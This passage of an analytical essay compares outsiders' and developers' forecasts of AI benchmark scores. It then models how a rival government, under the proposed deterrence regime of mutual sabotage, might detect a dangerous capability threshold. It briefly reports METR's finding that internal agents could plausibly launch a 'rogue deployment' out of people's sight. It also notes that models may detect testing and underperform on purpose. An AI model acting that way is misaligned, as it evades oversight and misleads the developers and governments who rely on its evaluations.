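Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters predicted 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, where forecasters had predicted 70.4%.

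The size of the miss on MATH depended on the day the question closed. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results happened to appear that same day. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high. Forecasting the best score on a given date requires predicting when results will be published as well as what models can do, and Google's own researchers had an advantage in predicting publication dates.

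Steinhardt then made his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training. He gave a full range of possible scores for June 2023, as did Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU fell at the 66th percentile of his range, meaning he had given a 34% chance to a higher score. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress on that benchmark. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU badly, even though their forecasts closed a month after his.

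This is probably the best evidence that outsiders could foresee a score like GPT-4's before the model existed. Steinhardt was predicting the best result from any company, so he didn't need to know OpenAI's plans. He listed ways models might improve, guessed how much each would add, and gave a wide range. Some of his reasoning was wrong; for example, he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. His range was wide enough to allow for these mistakes, but two questions are far too few to show that he could forecast reliably.

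### Forecasts of agents for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) developed a method to predict how well AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own, would do on three benchmarks. The method uses only information that developers usually publish.

They compared six forecasting methods. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then converted it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid. One measure, PC-1, combines a model's results on several benchmarks, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

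The researchers tested the six methods on 38 existing models, repeatedly fitting the curves to older models and forecasting newer ones. This table shows the typical error in percentage points (the root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large misses).

| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

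Release date predicted capabilities better than compute did in every method that used an intermediate step. Later models are usually built with better methods as well as more compute, and a compute figure leaves out the methods. An outsider who doesn't know a model's compute may therefore lose little accuracy when forecasting the best model of the day. However, the comparison covers few frontier models, and some of the forecasts reached only two months ahead.

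Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings as an intermediate step in their forecasts, since almost every frontier model has one. Because scores depend so much on elicitation, they made a low forecast that assumes simple tools and a high one that assumes the best available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified with their simple tools, but 62.2% with the best public set-up.

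Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. It also reports a survey from about a year earlier in which 421 people forecast the same benchmarks. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Pimpale, low | Pimpale, high | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
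| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both groups overestimated the software score by 6 or 7 points and underestimated the hacking score by 16 or 20 points. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, but it is well above the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues. They had expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, about a year later than it happened. Their 95% range, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was so wide that it is of little use for planning.

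The researchers had warned that they fitted their curves mostly to models that predated the rise of reasoning models. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, says some of the researchers thought the estimates were too low for this reason. The reliance on older models probably explains part of the miss on hacking and AI research, but not why the high forecast for software exceeded the actual result.

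The survey's respondents made a different mistake on Cybench. Judging by their comments, many did not extrapolate the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Unlike insiders, people who forecast from public results have to predict what developers will publish.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels in 2025, which is much closer to forecasting a dangerous threshold.

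| Change in risk level | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before its question could be resolved. For the other three forecasts, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") is 0.26. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are too few to show whether the forecasters had any skill.

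Respondents' biggest error was about weapons. Many correctly doubted that models would devise truly new threats, but they didn't expect models to give much help to people with only basic training. They also had to predict how cautious OpenAI would be, because the company first treated a system as High in biology only as a precaution.

### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, says the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the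 problem set for the third quarter of 2025, so the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

As a reader pointed out, the problem set was small, and GPT-5.2 solved five of its 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. Later problem sets may be harder, in which case 33% overstates the model's ability. The experts' forecast was still clearly wrong, because GPT-5.2 reached within weeks the score they had expected in five years.

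In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast task length as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR's measure is like AISI's for hacking and uses the same 80% success rate, but its tasks are software tasks. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

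The experts' forecast implied that task length would double about every seven months, but task length on METR's chart doubled in less than three weeks. Most of that jump came from a delay in measurement. Anthropic had announced the model behind the jump before the survey opened, so the forecasters could have known that the chart was missing a much stronger model. The experts may still be right, but only if the best result rises by no more than about 20 minutes by the end of the year.

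Individual forecasters have also underestimated recent models. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above expectations. The researcher treated this as normal variation until the next model, Opus 4.6, beat expectations again. Another forecaster had given an 80% chance that AI would not be able to play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026, but judged in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), that this had probably already proved wrong. One such failure is weak evidence of overconfidence, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five, but repeated misses in the same direction are more of a concern.

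### Outsiders with inside access

Some outside analysts see part of what the developers see. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

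This was a judgement about existing models. Evaluators like METR also try to judge whether a developer's next models would be dangerous, which is safest to do when the current model is far below the dangerous level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do three-hour tasks, that task length doubles every four months, and that evaluators think the danger starts at 40 hours. A model released six months later should manage about 8.5 hours. If it were seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview was on hacking, it would manage about 28 hours, still below 40. The evaluators could reasonably call the next model safe without predicting its score closely, but they couldn't do so if the danger started at 16 hours.

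Testing a finished model doesn't show evaluators what the developer has learned from small training runs of the next one. AISI tests frontier models itself, yet Mythos Preview performed well above AISI's trends for hacking ability.

Evaluators may also run out of tests. In an informal poll quoted on the prediction market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, 10 to 12 METR staff forecast the longest task that a model would complete half the time by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question could be settled.

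METR has also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on dangerous thresholds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI sped up AI research. Their forecasts might help a government prepare, but they cover the whole field over several years, not the results of any particular training run.

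### How large the developers' advantage seems to be

Developers probably have the largest advantage over outsiders in predicting pre-training loss. A developer can fit a curve to its own small runs, while an outsider has to borrow another company's curve and guess the compute. Outsiders also usually can't check their loss forecasts. The LessWrong author predicted a loss of 1.87 for GPT-4, but OpenAI published the model's loss only on the company's own code, so the two figures can't be compared.

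For broad benchmarks like MMLU, the gap between outside analysts and developers may be only a few points. Correcting the compute figure removed most of the error in the GPT-4 forecast, and Steinhardt, who had no private information, gave a range that contained the right answer. The gap should be wider when a developer changes its methods, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, because outsiders can't extrapolate from experiments they don't know about.

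The cases of Mythos Preview and Astra provide little evidence that, before training, developers can foresee dangerous skills much further ahead than outsiders can. Developers' clearest advantage is that they can measure a model before the public knows it exists, which for Mythos Preview was about six weeks earlier.

These estimates are rough because developers and outsiders have almost never forecast the same thing. Outsiders mostly predict the best public score by a certain date, while developers predict one planned model's score and usually keep the result private. For a fair comparison, both would have to register forecasts of the same model's score before training, and do so many times. Suppose a developer's forecasts are typically off by 3 points and an outsider's by 6, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The outsider would still be closer about 30% of the time, so a single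 comparison could easily suggest that the developer is the worse forecaster.

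## What developers' uncertainty means for a rival watching for a dangerous threshold

A foreign government tracking another country's AI projects is in the position of an outside analyst, except that it also has spies. It can tolerate an error of a few points on a benchmark, but it needs to know if a rival is about to build a model that could disable its defences. Some strategists expect governments to attack a rival's projects before that happens. To attack in time, a government would have to know how close the rival was, and the rival's own developers may not know that before they train the model.

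### The proposal for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other country. It therefore predicts that rivals will sabotage any attempt to gain such control, by secretly degrading training runs or, at the extreme, by physically damaging data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that helped to prevent nuclear war. If both sides expect sabotage, neither has much to gain from seeking sole control.

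The sabotage has to come before the project "nears completion", so each side must recognise a rival's bid for dominance while it is under way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to rely on espionage at first, then to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They also want governments to learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

### Could a rival see the threshold coming?

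The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, from radioactive dust that American and British weather aircraft collected on paper filters. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials refused for a while to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any trace like that dust.

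In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold details why a rival's AI progress is hard to monitor. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong reasoning model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that a dozen or more American companies are working on frontier models, often at several sites, and that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.

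*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to addressing how a rival could detect a dangerous threshold. MIRI, which favours stopping the development of advanced AI altogether, argues that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a foreign government has the same problem and must also watch from a distance. MIRI also argues that the plan for inspections is circular, because a government would have to threaten sabotage over a line it can't monitor to get the inspections that would let it monitor that line.

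RAND researchers made a related objection in March 2025, warning that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, who quotes this warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would be an obvious moment to attack.

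Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that visibility would be poor in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. This is true, but it doesn't help a government that has to judge what its rival is doing. They also argue that a threshold can deter without being precise. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat.

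Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is to watch for an activity instead of a skill. They propose fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors, as the line. A spy could look for this without forecasting what any model will be able to do. They say most projections give such a process months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. MIRI thinks it might go much faster. It also expects companies to hand over research gradually, so that a rival can never identify the day a company crossed the line.

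### What perfect spying could reveal before training

For thresholds based on a model's skills, it is possible to work out how much spying could help. Suppose the rival knows nothing that the developer doesn't also know, and that both make the best forecast their information allows. The rival's uncertainty then has two parts:

outsider's average variance = developer's remaining variance + variance due to what is hidden

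Variance is the average squared error of a forecast, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical size for the error. The variance of the rival's forecast is the developer's own variance plus the variance that comes from not knowing the developer's secrets. The two add up because the developer has already used everything it knows, so its remaining error is unrelated to those secrets. Spying can remove the variance that comes from the secrets, but not the developer's own.

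In an invented example, a government wants to predict how well a planned model will hack, measured in points on some scale. The developer's forecast has a standard deviation of 6 points. The government lacks some of the developer's information, which adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, so its own forecast has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²), or 10 points. If its spies stole every file the developer has, this would fall only to 6, because the developer doesn't yet know how well the model will hack either.

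If the danger threshold is 12 points above the model's expected score and the errors follow a bell curve, the government sees an 11.5% chance that the model will cross the threshold. If the developer has the same central estimate, it sees only a 2.3% chance. The government's greater worry is reasonable because it hasn't seen the secret files. They might contain a forecast 8 points higher than its own, which would put the chance at 25%, or one 8 points lower, which would put it at about 0.04%. Averaged over all the forecasts the files might contain, the chance is 11.5%.

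### Why secrets are worth more after the run

Once the developer has trained and tested the model, it knows much more about its capabilities. Suppose the standard deviation of the developer's estimate falls to 2 points, while the government's stays at 10 because it has seen none of the results.

| | Before training | After training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard deviation | 6 | 2 |
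| Standard deviation due to hidden information | 8 | 9.8 |
| Government's standard deviation without spying | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the government's variance that perfect spying removes | 64% | 96% |

A spy's best opportunity to learn that a model may have crossed a dangerous threshold therefore comes after testing, when the spy's government has the least time to respond. Before training, that government could still press its rival to delay or cancel the run. Once the model has been tested, the developer can copy it to other sites and put it to work. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out the Critical threshold.

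Spying during the run falls somewhere in between. Each checkpoint test reduces the developer's uncertainty, so stolen results become more informative as the time left to act gets shorter. Sabotage at that stage may also achieve less than it seems to because, as MIRI points out, the developer can resume from the last good checkpoint.

### Where the calculation could be wrong

A rival government that has its own AI projects, or spies on several companies at once, could combine their results and forecast a model better than the company building it. Its forecast error could then be smaller than the developer's 6 points. This seems most likely when another company has already tried the method the developer is about to use.

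The developer may also be overconfident, as the designers of Castle Bravo seem to have been about its yield, and a spy who relies on a stolen forecast would make the same mistake. If the developer claims a standard deviation of 6 points but the true figure is 9, the chance of crossing the threshold is 9.1% instead of 2.3%. To detect the overconfidence, the spy would need the developer's past forecasts and their results, and the developer may never have recorded them.

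The two sides may disagree about where the threshold is. OpenAI wrote its own definition of a Critical model and still needed weeks of testing to decide whether Astra met it. If the government's uncertainty about the threshold has a standard deviation of 5 points, perfect spying leaves it with 7.8 points of uncertainty before training and 5.4 after testing, instead of the 6 and 2 it would have if it knew the threshold. Better spying can't reduce the uncertainty about the threshold, though talks between the two governments might.

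IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* goes further and says that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between the two countries matters instead. A government watching the gap has to forecast its own models as well as its rival's. If its forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points for its own next model and 10 for the rival's, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the gap is 11.7 points. Perfect spying would reduce that to 8.5 if it let the government forecast the rival's model as accurately as its own. Both figures would be lower if the same surprises tended to affect both countries, as a published breakthrough would.

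Mythos Preview showed that no single scale covers every dangerous skill either. If a government worries about five separate skills, each with a 2.3% chance of crossing its threshold, the chance that at least one crosses is 11%. A government without spies, which would estimate 11.5% for each skill, would put that chance at 46%. These figures assume the skills are independent, but in practice they tend to improve together, which lowers the totals.

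Finally, stolen reports may be false. Arnold expects a country that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes it look less advanced than it is. This makes reassuring reports less useful than alarming ones. Suppose the government starts with an estimate of 11.5% that the model is above the threshold, and that an honest test report is right 95% of the time for any model. An honest report that the model is below the threshold lowers the estimate to 0.7%. If the government thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer would plant such a report whatever the truth, the estimate falls only to 6.5%. An alarming report raises it to 71% whether or not the government suspects this, because nobody in this example would plant an alarming report.

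Staff can also write honest reports that are wrong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that did badly on purpose would mislead both its developer and the spy. Tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do could mislead them too. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note that reasoning has made it harder to know what models can do.

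Most of these problems leave the rival more uncertain than in the example, and several matter most after testing, when the developer's own error was expected to be small. Spying late probably does help the rival, but by less than a fall from 10 points to 2.

### When a rough warning is enough

A government might reply that it doesn't need to know a model's score to within 6 points, because it may get enough warning from watching the developer. Data centres for frontier models are too large and hot to hide easily, and a company's hiring, chip orders and public statements reveal much of what it intends.

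A rough estimate is enough when the threshold is far above the expected score. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a government that sees an 11.5% chance of crossing a threshold 12 points above its estimate would see a 0.6% chance if the threshold were 25 points above, and 0.003% if it were 40. It could then do without espionage. A rough estimate is also enough when the expected score is far above the threshold, because the model will almost certainly cross it. Precise information matters when the expected score is closer to the threshold, and a country in a close race should expect to spend some time in that position.

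A rough warning also requires a reasonably steady link between compute and danger. Reasoning models weakened that link, because a little reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability. Pruet and colleagues list questions that developers have yet to answer, including how much compute and research it takes to reach key capability thresholds. If OpenAI's staff consider that question open, a foreign government can't answer it from satellite photographs of a data centre.

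MIRI would have governments limit the production of advanced chips or the amount of compute in one place, long before anyone could train a dangerous model. Inspectors could then count machines, and nobody would have to forecast a model's capabilities. The limit would also stop many harmless models and delay their benefits. Someone would still have to choose the number, but a limit with a generous margin doesn't depend on an accurate forecast. Governments would have to reduce the permitted compute over time if developers kept finding ways to get more capability from less compute.

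A rough warning is a good enough reason to ask the other government what it is doing or to repair one's own computer systems, but a poor reason to bomb a data centre.

### Missed crossings and false alarms

A government can fail to act before a rival's model crosses the threshold, or it can act against a model that never would have crossed it. Arnold gives an example of each mistake. American agencies might not notice that Chinese developers had adopted a powerful new design, or they might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was advancing rapidly when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

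People often discuss these as separate dangers, but one decision produces both. A government has to choose how high the chance of a crossing must be before it acts. If M is the cost of a missed crossing and F is the cost of a false alarm, it should act when the chance is above:

F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally bad, this gives 50%. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad, it gives 10%. Lowering the figure means fewer missed crossings and more false alarms.

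To see what information adds, suppose 1,000 planned models look the same from outside and each has an 11.5% chance of crossing the threshold, as in the earlier example. About 115 of them will cross it.

| What the government knows | Acts when the chance is above | Crossings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 10% | 0 | 885 |
| Public information only | 50% | 115 | 0 |
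| The developer's forecast before training | 10% | 13 | 193 |
| The developer's forecast before training | 50% | 69 | 20 |
| The developer's results after testing | 10% | 3 | 55 |
| The developer's results after testing | 50% | 18 | 13 |

Without spies, the government can't tell the models apart, so it must act against all of them or none. Even if it knows everything the developer knows before training, it misses 69 of the 115 threshold crossings if it waits until a crossing is more likely than not. The developer didn't expect those models to cross either. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the government's best policy before training is to act whenever the probability of a crossing is at least 10%, which produces about 15 false alarms for every missed crossing.

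The test results reduce both mistakes, but the last two rows overstate the government's success. A crossing counts as caught in those rows when the government learns of it, even though the developer already has the model by then.

Both errors could do enormous harm. China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a decisive advantage for its rival. Under this rule, a government that thinks a missed crossing would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the chance of a crossing reaches 1%. In the example, public information alone would lead it to attack every time.

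The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can often wait for better information. Waiting is more useful if the developer is about to run informative tests, and less useful if the model could be used or copied soon after them. The late arrival of good information is most dangerous when the model could be used or copied that soon, because a government that expects to have no time to act after testing has a reason to act on a bad forecast beforehand.

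Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments escalate gradually, starting with small responses and keeping severe sabotage for the riskiest projects. Each response has its own F in the rule. An unnecessary demand for an inspection does little harm, so a government can make one when the chance of danger is 1% or 2%, while an attack on a data centre should require a chance much closer to certainty. This is sensible as long as the rival recognises the small steps as small, but a company that finds a foreign agency in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder is measuring its progress, stealing its methods or preparing to wreck the training run.

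Mazarr proposes instead that both countries formally promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and making their own societies harder to harm. Neither side could fully trust the promise. But defences against hacking or a man-made disease are useful whether or not a particular model crosses the threshold, so a government that builds them loses much less when its forecast is wrong.
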